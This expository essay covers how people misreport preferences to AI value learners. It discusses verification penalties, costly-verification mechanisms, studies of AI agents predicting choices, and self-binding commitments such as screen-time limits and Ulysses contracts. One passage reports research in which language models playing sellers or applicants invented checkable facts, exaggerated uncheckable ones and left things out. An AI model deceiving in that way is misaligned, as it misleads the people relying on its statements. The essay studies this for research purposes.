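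Many reports of preferences also don't look like statements. Someone who skips a song they enjoy, or ranks a safe school first, may feel they are making a move in a game, much like the workers who typed "Option B". Wording such as "I would rather go to this school than any other" might make more people reluctant to misreport.

Relying on people's honesty also gives more influence to those who are willing to lie. Suppose the office thermostat averages the temperatures that three occupants report, each of which must be between 15 and 30 degrees. Two occupants want 18 and 20 and are too honest to exaggerate. If the third, who wants 25, reports 30, the room warms from 21 degrees to about 22.7, and the two honest occupants are worse off than if everyone had told the truth.

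## Checking stated preferences against behavior

A value learner that can observe people's behavior does not have to rely on their honesty alone. If an office worker asks the thermostat for 30 degrees but keeps their living room at 24, the living room setting is evidence that they exaggerated. If the designer penalizes the gap between reports and behavior, large exaggerations may no longer be worthwhile. Honest people will bear some of the penalty too, because behavior is an imperfect guide to what people want.

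### A penalty for the gap

Suppose two people share an office and the thermostat averages their reports. One of them truly wants t degrees and reports x, and the other reports r. The system also observes the first person's behavior b, such as the temperature they keep at home, and charges them λ times the squared gap between report and behavior. Their total loss is

((x + r)/2 − t)² + λ(x − b)².

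Assume that b equals t on average and that the person reports before knowing exactly what the record will show. The expected loss is lowest where

(x + r − 2t)/2 + 2λ(x − t) = 0,

so the person exaggerates by

x − t = (t − r) / (1 + 4λ).

The table shows what happens when the person wants 24 degrees and the other reports 20, assuming the behavior record is typically off by about 2 degrees (a noise variance of 4).

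| Penalty strength λ | Best report | Room temperature | Average penalty for an honest report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 28 | 24 | 0 |
| 1/4 | 26 | 23 | 1 |
| 1 | 24.8 | 22.4 | 4 |
| 4 | 24.2 | 22.1 | 16 |

An honest report would put the room at 22, so a λ of 1 removes most of the distortion. But an honest person still faces an average penalty of λ times the variance of the noise. When λ is 1, that penalty is 4, which is as bad as sitting in a room two degrees from one's ideal. Exaggerating by 0.8 degrees adds only 0.64, so most of the penalty comes from noise even for someone who lies.

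The penalty also stops escalation when everyone exaggerates. If the other person truly wants 20 degrees and faces the same penalty, each exaggerates by 1/λ degrees. With λ at 1, they report 25 and 19, and the room settles at 22, as it would if both had been honest.

All of this depends on behavior reflecting people's true preferences on average. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that no amount of observed behavior can establish that it does. Someone may want 24 degrees but heat their home to 21 because they cannot afford more. With λ at 1, their best report is 22.4, because the penalty gives them a reason to understate what they want and bring their report closer to their behavior.

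### Checking only some claims

Instead of charging for every gap, a designer could ignore small ones and reject any report that strays too far from a person's behavior. Economists call this partial verification, because a person's true preferences limit which reports they can send. Green and Laffont (1986), in *Partially Verifiable Information and Mechanism Design*, worked out when the revelation principle still holds under such limits. *Project selection with partially verifiable information* (2020) calls their requirement the Nested Range Condition: if one person can pass for a second, and the second for a third, then the first can also pass for the third. The condition holds when listeners can hide part of their history but cannot invent any.

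With a tolerance of two degrees, someone who wants 20 can claim 22, and someone who wants 22 can claim 24, but someone who wants 20 cannot claim 24. Suppose the designer wants to give a heater to everyone who wants at least 22 degrees. If a claim of 22 is enough, people who want 20 will make it. If the designer requires a claim of 24, the right people get heaters, but those who want 22 have to exaggerate.

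Checking everyone is expensive and often unnecessary. *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (Townsend, 1979) studies agreements in which only one side knows the outcome unless someone pays to verify it. When the agreement fixes in advance which reports to verify, the best agreement verifies only reports of bad outcomes. For example, people with insurance file a claim only when their loss exceeds the deductible, and firms open their books to creditors only when they cannot pay. Creditors don't need to check a firm that pays in full, because it has nothing to gain by overstating its results.

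Townsend also found that random checks can do better. If a lie is worth 8 dollars, a 10 percent chance of a check with a 100-dollar penalty deters it, and so does a 1 percent chance with a 1,000-dollar penalty. If there is no limit to how severe a penalty can be, the chance of a check can be close to zero.

When several people compete for one thing, a single check may be enough. *Optimal Allocation with Costly Verification* (Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman, 2014) gives the example of a dean with one job slot for several departments, each of which knows how much good the slot would do there. The best rule names a favored department in advance. That department gets the slot without a check unless another department's claim, minus the cost of checking it, exceeds a threshold. In that case, the dean checks only the department whose claim is highest after subtracting the cost of checking, and gives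 it the slot if the claim is true. Other things equal, a department is more likely to be favored if it costs more to check.

A similar rule works for decisions that affect everyone. In the model in *Costly Verification in Collective Decisions* (Erlanson and Kleiner, 2019), people vote for or against a new policy and may add a specific claim about how much it matters. Suppose a plain vote counts for 3, and a vote with a claim counts for the claimed value minus 1, the cost of checking it. Ann supports a new heating system and claims a value of 8, so her vote counts for 7. Ben and Cal cast plain votes against it. The new system wins by 7 to 6, but it would have lost if Ann had cast a plain vote, so the designer checks her claim and keeps the old system if the claim is false. If Ben had voted with Ann, the new system would have won without her claim, and no one would have needed to check it.

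This rule requires the designer to commit to checking. If the rule works, no one lies, so the checks cost money without catching anyone, and the designer will be tempted to stop.

Unreliable checks limit how much influence the designer can safely give anyone. If a check catches a lie with probability p, no claim should give a person more than 1/(1 − p) times the chance of getting their way that the weakest claim would give them. When checks miss half of all lies, a strong claim can at most double that chance. Erlanson and Kleiner assume that checks sometimes miss lies but never flag an honest person as lying. They are also concerned with hard facts, such as the savings from a merger, and regard preferences as the standard example of something no one can verify.

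Sometimes a system can check a stated preference only after it has acted, for example when a user never uses a feature they demanded. *Optimal Allocation With Ex Post Verification And Limited Penalties* (2017) analyzes this situation for people competing for a prize. If there are many competitors, the best rule shortlists everyone who claims more than a threshold, along with some of the others. The winner is drawn at random from this shortlist, so a claim far above the threshold has no advantage over one just above it.

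### Giving people what they asked for

Preferences leave no record to check, but a designer can test them by carrying out some of the choices that people say they would make. Suppose the person who wants 24 degrees shares the office four days a week and has it to themselves on the fifth. The thermostat averages both reports on shared days and follows this person's report exactly on the fifth. If they report 28, they get their ideal temperature on four days but are too hot on the fifth, so their best report is now 26.

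If the system carries out a report exactly in a share q of cases, the person exaggerates as much as they would under a penalty with λ equal to q/(1 − q). For example, carrying out the report exactly one day in five is equivalent to a λ of 1/4. Unlike the penalty, this method needs no record of behavior and does not penalize honest people for noise, since they only get what they asked for. It works only where the system can give one person their choice without imposing it on others, so it can't be used for many questions about how a shared chatbot should behave.

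Fickinger and colleagues apply the same principle to people who teach a robot by demonstration. In what they call a collegial mechanism, the demonstrations are real work whose results matter to the people who do it. Each person chooses a demonstration to maximize

β × (its direct value to them) + (the expected value to them of what the robot does afterward),

where β measures how much the direct results matter compared with the robot's later actions.

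Their Proposition 2 assumes that values are whole numbers from 0 to M. If β is greater than M, then every mechanism is straightforward, meaning that each person has a strategy that is best whatever the others do. Suppose colleagues order their own lunches, and an assistant learns from the orders what to serve at a weekly team lunch. One colleague values curry at 3, pizza at 2 and salad at 0, and eats what they order four days a week, so β is 4. They would lose 4 points by ordering pizza to influence the team lunch, and could gain at most 3 from that lunch. They therefore order curry, whatever the assistant does with the information. The threshold of M applies to a single action. In a task with many steps, values add up, so the person's own stake has to be larger.

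People who are nearly indifferent need a much larger stake, because they lose little by lying. If the pizza is worth 2.9 instead of 2, β has to exceed 30. Proposition 3 covers such cases by dividing M by the smallest gap between anyone's best option and their next best.

Smaller stakes still reduce manipulation, which is why the manipulable share of preferences in the three-person plurality vote fell from a third to a ninth as β rose from 0 to 1. Suppose one voter values A at 0.5, B at 0.4 and C at 0.1, while the other two vote for B and C. Voting for A creates a three-way tie worth 0.33 on average, while voting for B yields 0.4, so a voter who cares only about the result (β = 0) votes for B. If the voter also receives whatever they vote for (β = 1), voting for A is worth 0.83 in total and voting for B 0.80, so they vote honestly. The same calculation for other values of β gives a manipulable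 share of 1/(3 + 6β), which shrinks as β grows but never reaches zero.

The stake required for honesty may be unrealistically high. On a simulated grid, Fickinger and colleagues found that their strategic demonstrator had a reason to be honest only when β was above 100. Someone who cleans their house once to train a robot that will clean it for ten years has a β far below 1. The method therefore becomes less reliable as people care more about what the system will do with what it learns from them.

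The stake must also come from the preference the system is trying to learn. Fickinger and colleagues argue that Microsoft's chatbot Tay would have avoided its troubles if it had read messages from people's work accounts, where racist remarks have consequences. That would probably have kept the pranksters away, but people at work hide opinions and jokes they fear an employer would dislike, so Tay would have learned what people dare to say there.

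Even an honest demonstration reveals only a person's favorite. If one person values three options at 0.6, 0.4 and 0, and another values them at 0, 0.4 and 0.6, the second option has the highest total, but neither person would demonstrate it. Fickinger and colleagues propose that the robot work with each person in turn and reward each action only the first time that person chooses it. Since people prefer good things sooner, they start with their favorite and work down, which reveals their whole ranking. With m possible actions, the best achievable total exceeds the robot's expected total by a factor that grows no faster than √(m log m).

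### Honest people whose words and choices disagree

People can act differently from what they say without having lied. Ellis and Huang measured how well words and choices predict later choices when people have good reason to be accurate. In their study, 267 people chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs, wrote instructions for an AI agent that would make similar choices for them, and then made 13 new choices themselves. The researchers paid out one decision at random, either the participant's own or the agent's, so misleading the agent could only cost the participant money.

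Copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then predicted the new choices from different information:

| What the agent received | New choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 65% |
| The person's written prompt | 71% |
| The person's 13 earlier choices | 74% |
| A prompt that Claude wrote from those choices | 73% |

Two of the earlier choices could match a written prompt only if they came from the harder questions or from questions designed to reveal departures from standard theory.

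People's difficulty in writing prompts explains most of the gap between 71 and 74 percent, since Claude's description of the same person's preferences worked about as well as the choices themselves. Claude's prompts were more than six times as long as people's and discussed expected value much more. Models also differ in how well they write prompts, and those by GPT-5.4 did no better than people's own.

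The agent given the prompt and the agent given the earlier choices made different predictions for about a quarter of the new choices. A developer who treated each disagreement as a lie would have wrongly accused many people who were trying to describe their preferences accurately. Past behavior was also an imperfect standard, since an agent that had seen 13 of a person's choices mispredicted 26 percent of the next 13. A conventional economic model fitted to the same choices did about as well.

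When a person's stated preferences conflict with their behavior, a system that has seen both must decide which to believe. Ellis and Huang found that Claude sided with the written prompt in 67 percent of conflicts, and GPT-5.4 in 49 percent. A false statement could therefore influence one model more than another, even if both have seen the same behavior.

### Behavior staged for the record

People who know that a system checks what they say against what they do have a reason to change their behavior too. Ellis and Huang avoided this problem by not telling participants that their final choices would serve as the benchmark. Otherwise, some might have followed their own instructions to make the agent look accurate instead of choosing what they preferred. Users of a deployed system would soon learn about such a check, and Cen and colleagues found that listeners changed their behavior after hearing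 a single description of how a music player learned.

The penalty model shows how much this weakens the check. Suppose that living as if one wanted b degrees instead of t costs a person κ(b − t)². They will then divide the lie between their words and their behavior, and the penalty will work as though its strength were only

λκ / (λ + κ).

This is always less than κ. If κ is 1/4 and λ is 1, the person who wants 24 degrees exaggerates by 2.2 degrees instead of 0.8. They also keep their home 1.8 degrees warmer than they like, to make the claim believable. Even an enormous penalty could not bring the exaggeration below 2 degrees. The check works only to the extent that the behavior is difficult or unpleasant to fake. The developer also loses an accurate record of home temperatures, because people change the temperature once it is used as evidence. Likes and skips are poorly suited to such a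 check because faking them takes almost no effort. Faking a preference for a lunch is harder because the person has to eat it.

Checking some statements can also shift lying to things no one can check. In *Verification Required*, Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein (2026) had five language models play both sides of simulated job applications, insurance claims and used-car sales. One model described a candidate, claim or car, and the other had a limited budget for checking the parts of the description that evidence could confirm. As the scope for checking changed, the models giving the descriptions shifted between inventing checkable facts, exaggerating uncheckable ones and leaving things out. If an office thermostat compared workers' reports with their home temperatures, they might state their ideal temperature accurately but exaggerate how uncomfortable they are when the office is colder.

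### False accusations and surveillance

As a check deters more people from lying, a larger share of the people it flags are honest. Suppose it flags 80 percent of liars and 5 percent of honest people. Among 1,000 people of whom 100 lie, it flags 80 liars and 45 honest people. If the threat of a penalty cuts the number of liars to 10, the check flags 8 liars and about 50 honest people. If the threat deters everyone, the check flags 50 people, all of them honest.

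Rare checks with heavy penalties concentrate the harm from false accusations on fewer people. Suppose a check wrongly accuses an honest person 5 percent of the time. With a 10 percent chance of a check and a 100-dollar penalty, 1 in 200 honest people loses 100 dollars. With a 1 percent chance and a 1,000-dollar penalty, 1 in 2,000 loses 1,000 dollars. The average loss per honest person is 50 cents in both cases, but a mistaken 1,000-dollar penalty could leave someone short of money for the month.

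Some honest people would face accusations more often than others. The squared penalty penalizes people in proportion to how erratic their behavior looks, which puts shift workers and anyone who shares a home or an account at a disadvantage. A developer could refund the average penalty from noise to everyone, but people with less regular lives than average would still lose overall. Checks on written instructions would also favor some people. Ellis and Huang found that the advantage of predicting from choices rather than prompts was smaller among people who were more patient and more comfortable with AI. Each additional departure from standard decision theory lowered the accuracy of predictions from a person's prompt by about 4 percentage points, and of predictions from their choices by less than 3.

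A developer can protect honest people from noise by observing them for longer. If daily readings of home temperature stray independently by about 2 degrees, the average over 16 days strays by only about half a degree. With λ at 1, this cuts an honest person's average penalty from 4 to 0.25. But the system then has to monitor everyone's home for 16 days, including the homes of people who have never exaggerated. No amount of monitoring helps someone who wants 24 degrees but can never afford more than 21.

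Some participants described using private browsing and extra accounts to Cen and colleagues. A check based on one account would miss what these people do elsewhere and might treat a mismatch between their stated preferences and their behavior on that account as misreporting. To include the missing behavior, a developer would have to link each person's accounts and devices, which would give people who value their privacy more reason to hide behavior that would have confirmed what they said.

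## Statements meant to bind one's future self

A person's words and behavior can also disagree because they want different things at different times. They may then misreport their preferences to control their own later behavior, like the thermostat user who exaggerates in the morning to keep the heating down at night.

### A preference that reverses overnight

The economist Robert Strotz analyzed such conflicts in 1955. In the standard model, which David Laibson applied to saving in 1997, a person judges a plan on any given day by

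u(today) + β × [δ × u(tomorrow) + δ² × u(the day after) + …].

The factor δ is an ordinary discount for each day of delay. The factor β is an extra discount on everything that is not immediate, and a person with β below 1 has present bias.

Suppose watching videos tonight is worth 6 points of pleasure and costs 10 points tomorrow, when the person is tired and behind on their work. Let β be 1/2 and δ be 1. Yesterday, both the pleasure and the cost lay in the future, so the person valued watching at

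1/2 × (6 − 10) = −2

and wanted an assistant to block the videos. Tonight the pleasure is immediate and only the cost is discounted:

6 − 1/2 × 10 = 1.

The person now wants to watch, though they have learned nothing new and had predicted the evening correctly. Without present bias, watching would have been worth −4 on both days.

Economists call the person at these two moments the earlier self and the later self. Suppose the assistant adds the values the two selves report for watching videos and blocks the videos when the total is negative. Honest reports give −1, so the block holds, but the later self can lift it by claiming that watching is worth 3. An earlier self who foresees this will claim to hate videos, and the later self will claim that tonight is an emergency. If the scale runs from −10 to 10 and a total of zero also keeps the block, the earlier self has to report −10, because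 the later self could outweigh anything milder.

If the earlier self rates watching videos at −10 and the later self rates it at 10, neither number measures how strongly the person feels. The later self would say 10 whether the videos were worth 6 or 60, and the earlier self would say −10 whether the harm the next day was 10 or 100. A value learner that averaged the two statements would conclude that the person was indifferent to videos.

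People misreport in this way only if they foresee their own temptation. Someone who expects to resist has no reason to exaggerate, so their initial report may be honest but too weak to bind them later.

### Commitment against flexibility

The assistant could end the contest by following the earlier self and ignoring the later one. This works well unless something happens that the earlier self did not expect. If a friend's concert streams live tonight and watching it is worth 12, then watching is worthwhile despite the loss of 10, even without present bias. Only the later self knows about the concert, but it would plead for the videos on any other night too, so the assistant cannot tell from the plea alone that tonight is different.

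Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2006), in *Commitment vs. Flexibility*, treated this as a problem of getting the truth from a later self with private information. Their model concerns spending and saving, but it also fits an evening divided between videos and sleep. Let c be the time spent on videos, k the time left for sleep, and θ how much videos matter tonight, which only the later self observes. The two selves value the evening at

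later self: θU(c) + βW(k)
earlier self: θU(c) + W(k).

They agree about θ but not about the weight on sleep. The later self will report θ honestly only if, for every true θ and every false report r,

θU(c(θ)) + βW(k(θ)) ≥ θU(c(r)) + βW(k(r)).

Amador and colleagues proved that, for a wide range of distributions of θ, the best rule guarantees a minimum for the future and lets the later self choose freely above it.

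Suppose there are 210 minutes to divide, U and W are logarithms, β is 1/2, and θ is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 2. The best rule then reserves 90 minutes for sleep, which caps videos at 120.

| How much videos matter (θ) | Earlier self would choose | Later self would choose | Result under the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 70 minutes | 105 minutes | 105 minutes |
| 1 | 105 minutes | 140 minutes | 120 minutes |
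| 2 | 140 minutes | 168 minutes | 120 minutes |

If the earlier self knew only that the later self wanted at least 120 minutes, they would choose 120. On the most important evenings the cap is 20 minutes too strict even by the earlier self's standards, and on quiet evenings it is too loose.

Amador and colleagues explain the cap by asking which later selves "can make a case for their preferences". A later self with a θ of 0.5 wants 105 minutes, which the earlier self would have accepted on an evening with a θ of 1. But the earlier self would never choose more than 140 minutes, so a request for 150 can only come from temptation. The best cap is below 140, because many requests just under 140 also come from temptation, and it falls further as present bias grows.

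Under this rule, neither self needs to lie. The later self gets their favorite time up to 120 minutes, and misreporting can't get them more. The earlier self sets the cap directly instead of stating an aversion for the assistant to weigh, so they can say exactly what they want. But the assistant must be bound to the rule, because an earlier self who expects it to give in will exaggerate again.

The same analysis applies to governments tempted to overspend. Halac and Yared model a fiscal rule as a mechanism that sets policy based on the economic shocks a government reports, and they allow shocks to persist from one period to the next.

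### Waiting periods and paid exits

A waiting period weakens temptation. If a request to lift the block takes effect only the next day, the person compares a future pleasure with a future cost and again values watching at −2. But the concert will be over by then. A 20-minute wait would leave time for most of the concert, but it helps only if 20 minutes is long enough for the videos to stop feeling immediate. The model does not specify how long the present lasts.

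The assistant could also let the later self lift the block with some effort. Suppose this takes tedious typing, which immediately subtracts 1.5 points. On an ordinary night the later self gains only 1 point by watching, so they leave the block alone. They will do the typing for the concert, which is still worth 0.5 points overall after subtracting the effort and tomorrow's loss.

The typing requirement does not separate all good requests from bad ones. The later self would also do the typing for a video worth 8, although the video does 10 in harm tomorrow. Raising the effort of typing to 5 would stop every video that does more harm than good. But the later self would still do the typing for the concert, and the effort would turn a gain of 2 into a loss of 3.

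The best contract can nevertheless make people waste money or effort. Amador and colleagues had concluded that it never does when only two circumstances are possible, such as an ordinary night and a concert night. Ambrus and Egorov corrected this in *Comment on “Commitment vs. Flexibility”* and showed that waste can also be optimal when there is a whole range of circumstances.

### Locked savings and screen-time limits

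Some people choose to restrict themselves when they get the chance. For *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, Ashraf, Karlan and Yin (2006) worked with a rural bank in the Philippines to offer 710 clients a savings account that locked their money until a date or balance they chose. The account paid the same 4 percent interest as an ordinary one, so the restriction was its only special feature, yet 202 clients (28.4 percent) opened one.

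After a year, savings had grown by 81 percentage points more in the group assigned to be offered the locked account than in the control group, or about 8 dollars more per person. Another group received a visit encouraging them to save in ordinary accounts. The average gains of this group and the locked-account group did not differ by a statistically significant amount, although people offered the locked account were 5.6 percentage points more likely to have increased their savings. Some of the locked-account group's average gain may therefore have come from the encouragement.

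The account also let clients withdraw early in an emergency if they brought a hospital bill, a family member's death certificate, or proof that they were moving away. No one did so in the first six months. Documents solve the problem of private information only for needs that leave a record, so they cannot verify a longing to watch a concert.

Screen-time limits come closer to what a digital assistant might enforce. For *Digital Addiction* (2022), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song studied about 2,000 American adults and gave some of them an app for setting daily limits on their other apps. Changes to a limit took effect the next day. Some participants could get extra time after a delay of up to 20 minutes, while others could not get any. Access to the limits reduced use of social media and web browsers by 22 minutes a day, or 16 percent, over 12 weeks. Although no one paid participants to set limits,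 78 percent set limits that constrained their use and kept them into the final weeks. Only about 4 percent permanently opted out.

Participants would have given up 4.20 dollars on average to keep the limits for another three weeks. They also knew their own habits fairly well, since the control group underestimated its future use by only about 4 percent. People with this much foresight could plausibly see a reason to exaggerate to an assistant that might give in, but the experiment did not test this, because participants set their limits directly and did not have to persuade an assistant to enforce them.

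The need for limits varied widely. *Digital addiction*, a later summary by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026), estimates that self-control problems added less than 10 minutes a day for 22 percent of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13 percent. It also cautions that the surveys guided participants through setting limits that matched their stated ideals, and that offering the feature alone would probably have had a smaller effect.

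### Why people rarely buy commitments

Outside experiments, few people pay to restrict their own choices. Laibson (2015), in *Why don't present-biased agents make commitments?*, showed that people with present bias can have good reasons not to. In his example, the effort of doing a one-hour task costs between 0 and 40 dollars, depending on the day, and each day of delay costs another 5 dollars. A person with a present-bias parameter (β) of 0.7 who fully understands their bias still prefers not to commit to a deadline. They expect to procrastinate, but a deadline might force them to do the task on an especially inconvenient day.

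Setting up a commitment also takes time or money. In Laibson's calculations, a price of 5 dollars removes nearly all demand for commitments, and people who underestimate their own bias want them even less. He predicted that free or nearly free commitments might still attract users, which fits the popularity of screen-time limits.

Refusing a commitment can therefore mean that someone has little present bias, does not recognize it, or values flexibility more. *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer* (2026), however, argues that people who know they face temptation will prefer commitment, while those who discount the future because it is uncertain will prefer flexibility, so offering both options reveals their motive.

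Accepting a commitment is also ambiguous evidence of a self-control problem. In *Who Chooses Commitment?*, Carrera, Royer and colleagues offered 1,248 gym users contracts that restricted or penalized them without any financial benefit. Many accepted and then exercised more, but they accepted partly because of mistaken beliefs and random errors in valuing the contracts. An assistant that took every request for a strict block as proof of a self-control problem would sometimes restrict people who did not need it.

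### Commitments that fail

A commitment that is too weak can be worse than none. Suppose someone believes their β is 0.6 when it is really 0.5. They expect tonight's videos to be worth 6 − 0.6 × 10 = 0, so they think a penalty of half a point will stop them. When the evening comes, watching is worth 6 − 0.5 × 10 = 1, which is more than the penalty, so they watch anyway and end up with both the tired morning and the penalty.

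In another Philippine experiment, reported in *When Commitment Fails*, John offered low-income people a savings plan with regular installments and let them choose their own penalty for missing payments. Average savings rose considerably, but 55 percent of the clients defaulted and lost money. John suggests this may be because the penalties they chose were too low.

Strict commitments can fail because people abandon them. *SwitchTube* (Lukoff, Rao and colleagues, 2023) describes earlier research on the tool HabitLab, which found that users started with demanding limits on their screen time and gradually moved to easier ones, while still expecting to return to the demanding ones. An assistant that treated the first setting as the user's true preference would be too strict for most of the period, and one that followed the latest setting would gradually stop helping.

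Lukoff and colleagues tested a softer arrangement with 46 people, who used three versions of a YouTube app for a week each. One opened with a search box, another with recommendations, and the third let people switch between the two. People who could switch reported more control and satisfaction, and their viewing matched their goals better. They often searched for what they wanted and then browsed. Keeping the recommendations out of sight at the start seems to have been enough for many people, even though the ability to switch might have undone the commitment. The trial was too short to show whether they would drift toward the easier setting, as HabitLab's users did.

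### Recommenders and assistants

A system that only watches what people do will mostly learn about the later self. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, modeled a recommender that is meant to make its users happy but measures this by how long they stay. Each user has an impulsive side, which moves on to the next item whenever the current one is tempting. Otherwise, the user's forward-looking side decides.

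Suppose a user enjoys an average of five videos per session and gets nothing from watching more. Each enjoyable video is worth 2 points, and every video takes up time worth 1 point. The three cases below differ only in how often a video tempts the user straight into the next one.

| Chance that a video is tempting | Average videos per visit | Value of a visit |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6 | 4 |
| 80% | 9 | 1 |
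| 90% | 14 | −4 |

As the videos become more tempting, visits grow from six videos to nine and the platform concludes that users are happier, although they get only a quarter of the benefit. At 90 percent, a visit would do more harm than good, so a user who foresees this stops visiting. The platform's most engaged users can therefore suddenly leave. A platform can also lengthen visits by offering videos that people enjoy for longer, so more engaging content is not always worse in this model.

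Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that platforms combine data on behavior with other information about what users want. Asking users is an obvious way to get that information, but if the answers determine what the platform shows them, a user's forward-looking side has a reason to overstate its regrets.

Some newer systems start from what the user says in advance. *State Your Intention to Steer Your Attention* (2025) presents an AI assistant built around a user's stated intention for using a device. A learning platform studied in 2026 went further and admitted students only at times they had booked. *Effects of a Behavioural Commitment Scheme on Study Regularity* (2026) contrasts the platform's success with an earlier trial that encouraged students to schedule their studies but did not enforce the schedule, and found no effect. The binding schedule is a plausible reason for the difference,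 but the two studies had different settings, and the newer one did not assign students to the scheme at random.

A system in which users book hours or state their task for the next hour does not need them to describe how strongly they feel, so they have little to exaggerate. A student can still book fewer hours than they think they should study. If an assistant decided for itself when an earlier instruction still applies, the user's earlier and later selves would again have competing reasons to persuade it.

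### Directives for a mental health crisis

Some people with severe mental illness write self-binding directives, also known as Ulysses contracts. While well, the person agrees to compulsory treatment during a future crisis, even if they refuse it then. Someone with bipolar disorder might ask to be hospitalized at the first signs of mania. According to *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives*, the person cannot revoke the directive in the circumstances for which they wrote it.

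Gergel, Das and colleagues (2021), in *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder*, analyzed explanations from 565 people with the diagnosis in the United Kingdom. Of these, 82 percent supported such directives, 12 percent opposed them and the rest were undecided. Most supporters said illness distorted their thinking, but 40 percent of opponents said their thinking when unwell was still valid. Only about 6 percent of recipients completed the survey, so the figures may not represent patients as a whole.

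Dutch law has allowed self-binding directives since 2008, but very few people have one. *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives* (van Melle, van der Ham and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with seven people who did, along with thirteen professionals and a policy expert. One patient explained that without a directive, doctors would have to wait until the patient became a danger to themselves or others, a level this patient never reached. The directive let the patient set an earlier threshold. Under the ordinary rules, the patient might have gotten help that early only by exaggerating the danger.

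Several interviewees thought that directives could also reduce compulsion, because treatment starts earlier or because the document reminds people of what they wanted. A statement may help even if it can be revoked. *Implementing Advance Choice Documents as Part of Routine Mental Health Care* (Namasaba, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) cites reviews finding that written statements of treatment preferences can reduce detentions by up to 25 percent.

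The hardest question is when a directive should take effect. Acting early prevents the most harm, but a person showing early signs of illness may still have the capacity to decide. *Against Ulysses contracts for patients with borderline personality disorder* objects that these contracts usually apply when the patient is probably still legally competent. Doctors would then be overruling a competent decision because of an older one.

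### Which self should decide

Amador and colleagues judge their rules by the earlier self's preferences, and Kleinberg and colleagues treat the forward-looking side's preferences as the person's "actual" ones. The video example offers a good argument for this. Each evening, only that evening's self wants to watch. The selves on all the days before would have chosen the block, and so would the one who wakes up tired the next morning, so siding with the planner means siding with the person at nearly every other moment of their life.

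But the self who plans an evening without videos does not have to sit through it. People planning ahead may give too little weight to how unpleasant a plan will be to carry out, and they may later change their minds for good reasons. Van Melle and colleagues report that critics of self-binding directives describe them as "self-paternalism" and worry about consent that has expired. On this view, the person who must live with the decision should be able to revoke it, and an assistant should impose little more than a waiting period.

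A third position is that whether the earlier or later self should prevail depends on why the preference changed. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), which studies people whose moral judgments shift over repeated rounds of feedback, distinguishes legitimate changes from illegitimate ones. An AI system should follow people's later answers if they reflect better-formed views, but it may be better to keep to the earlier answers if people have merely stopped considering all the information. This approach is more appealing than a fixed rule but harder to apply, because a user who says "I have thought about it and changed my mind" may be reporting a considered decision or saying whatever will lift the block.

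One possible test is whether people approve afterward. Gergel and colleagues note that in a small number of studies, a substantial share of patients looked back on their compulsory treatment as justified. An assistant could ask its user the next morning whether it had been right to keep the block in place. But by then the pleasure of the videos is in the past and the user is planning the next evening, so the answer again comes from the planner. If the answer also determines how strict the block will be that night, the user has the same reason as before to exaggerate.
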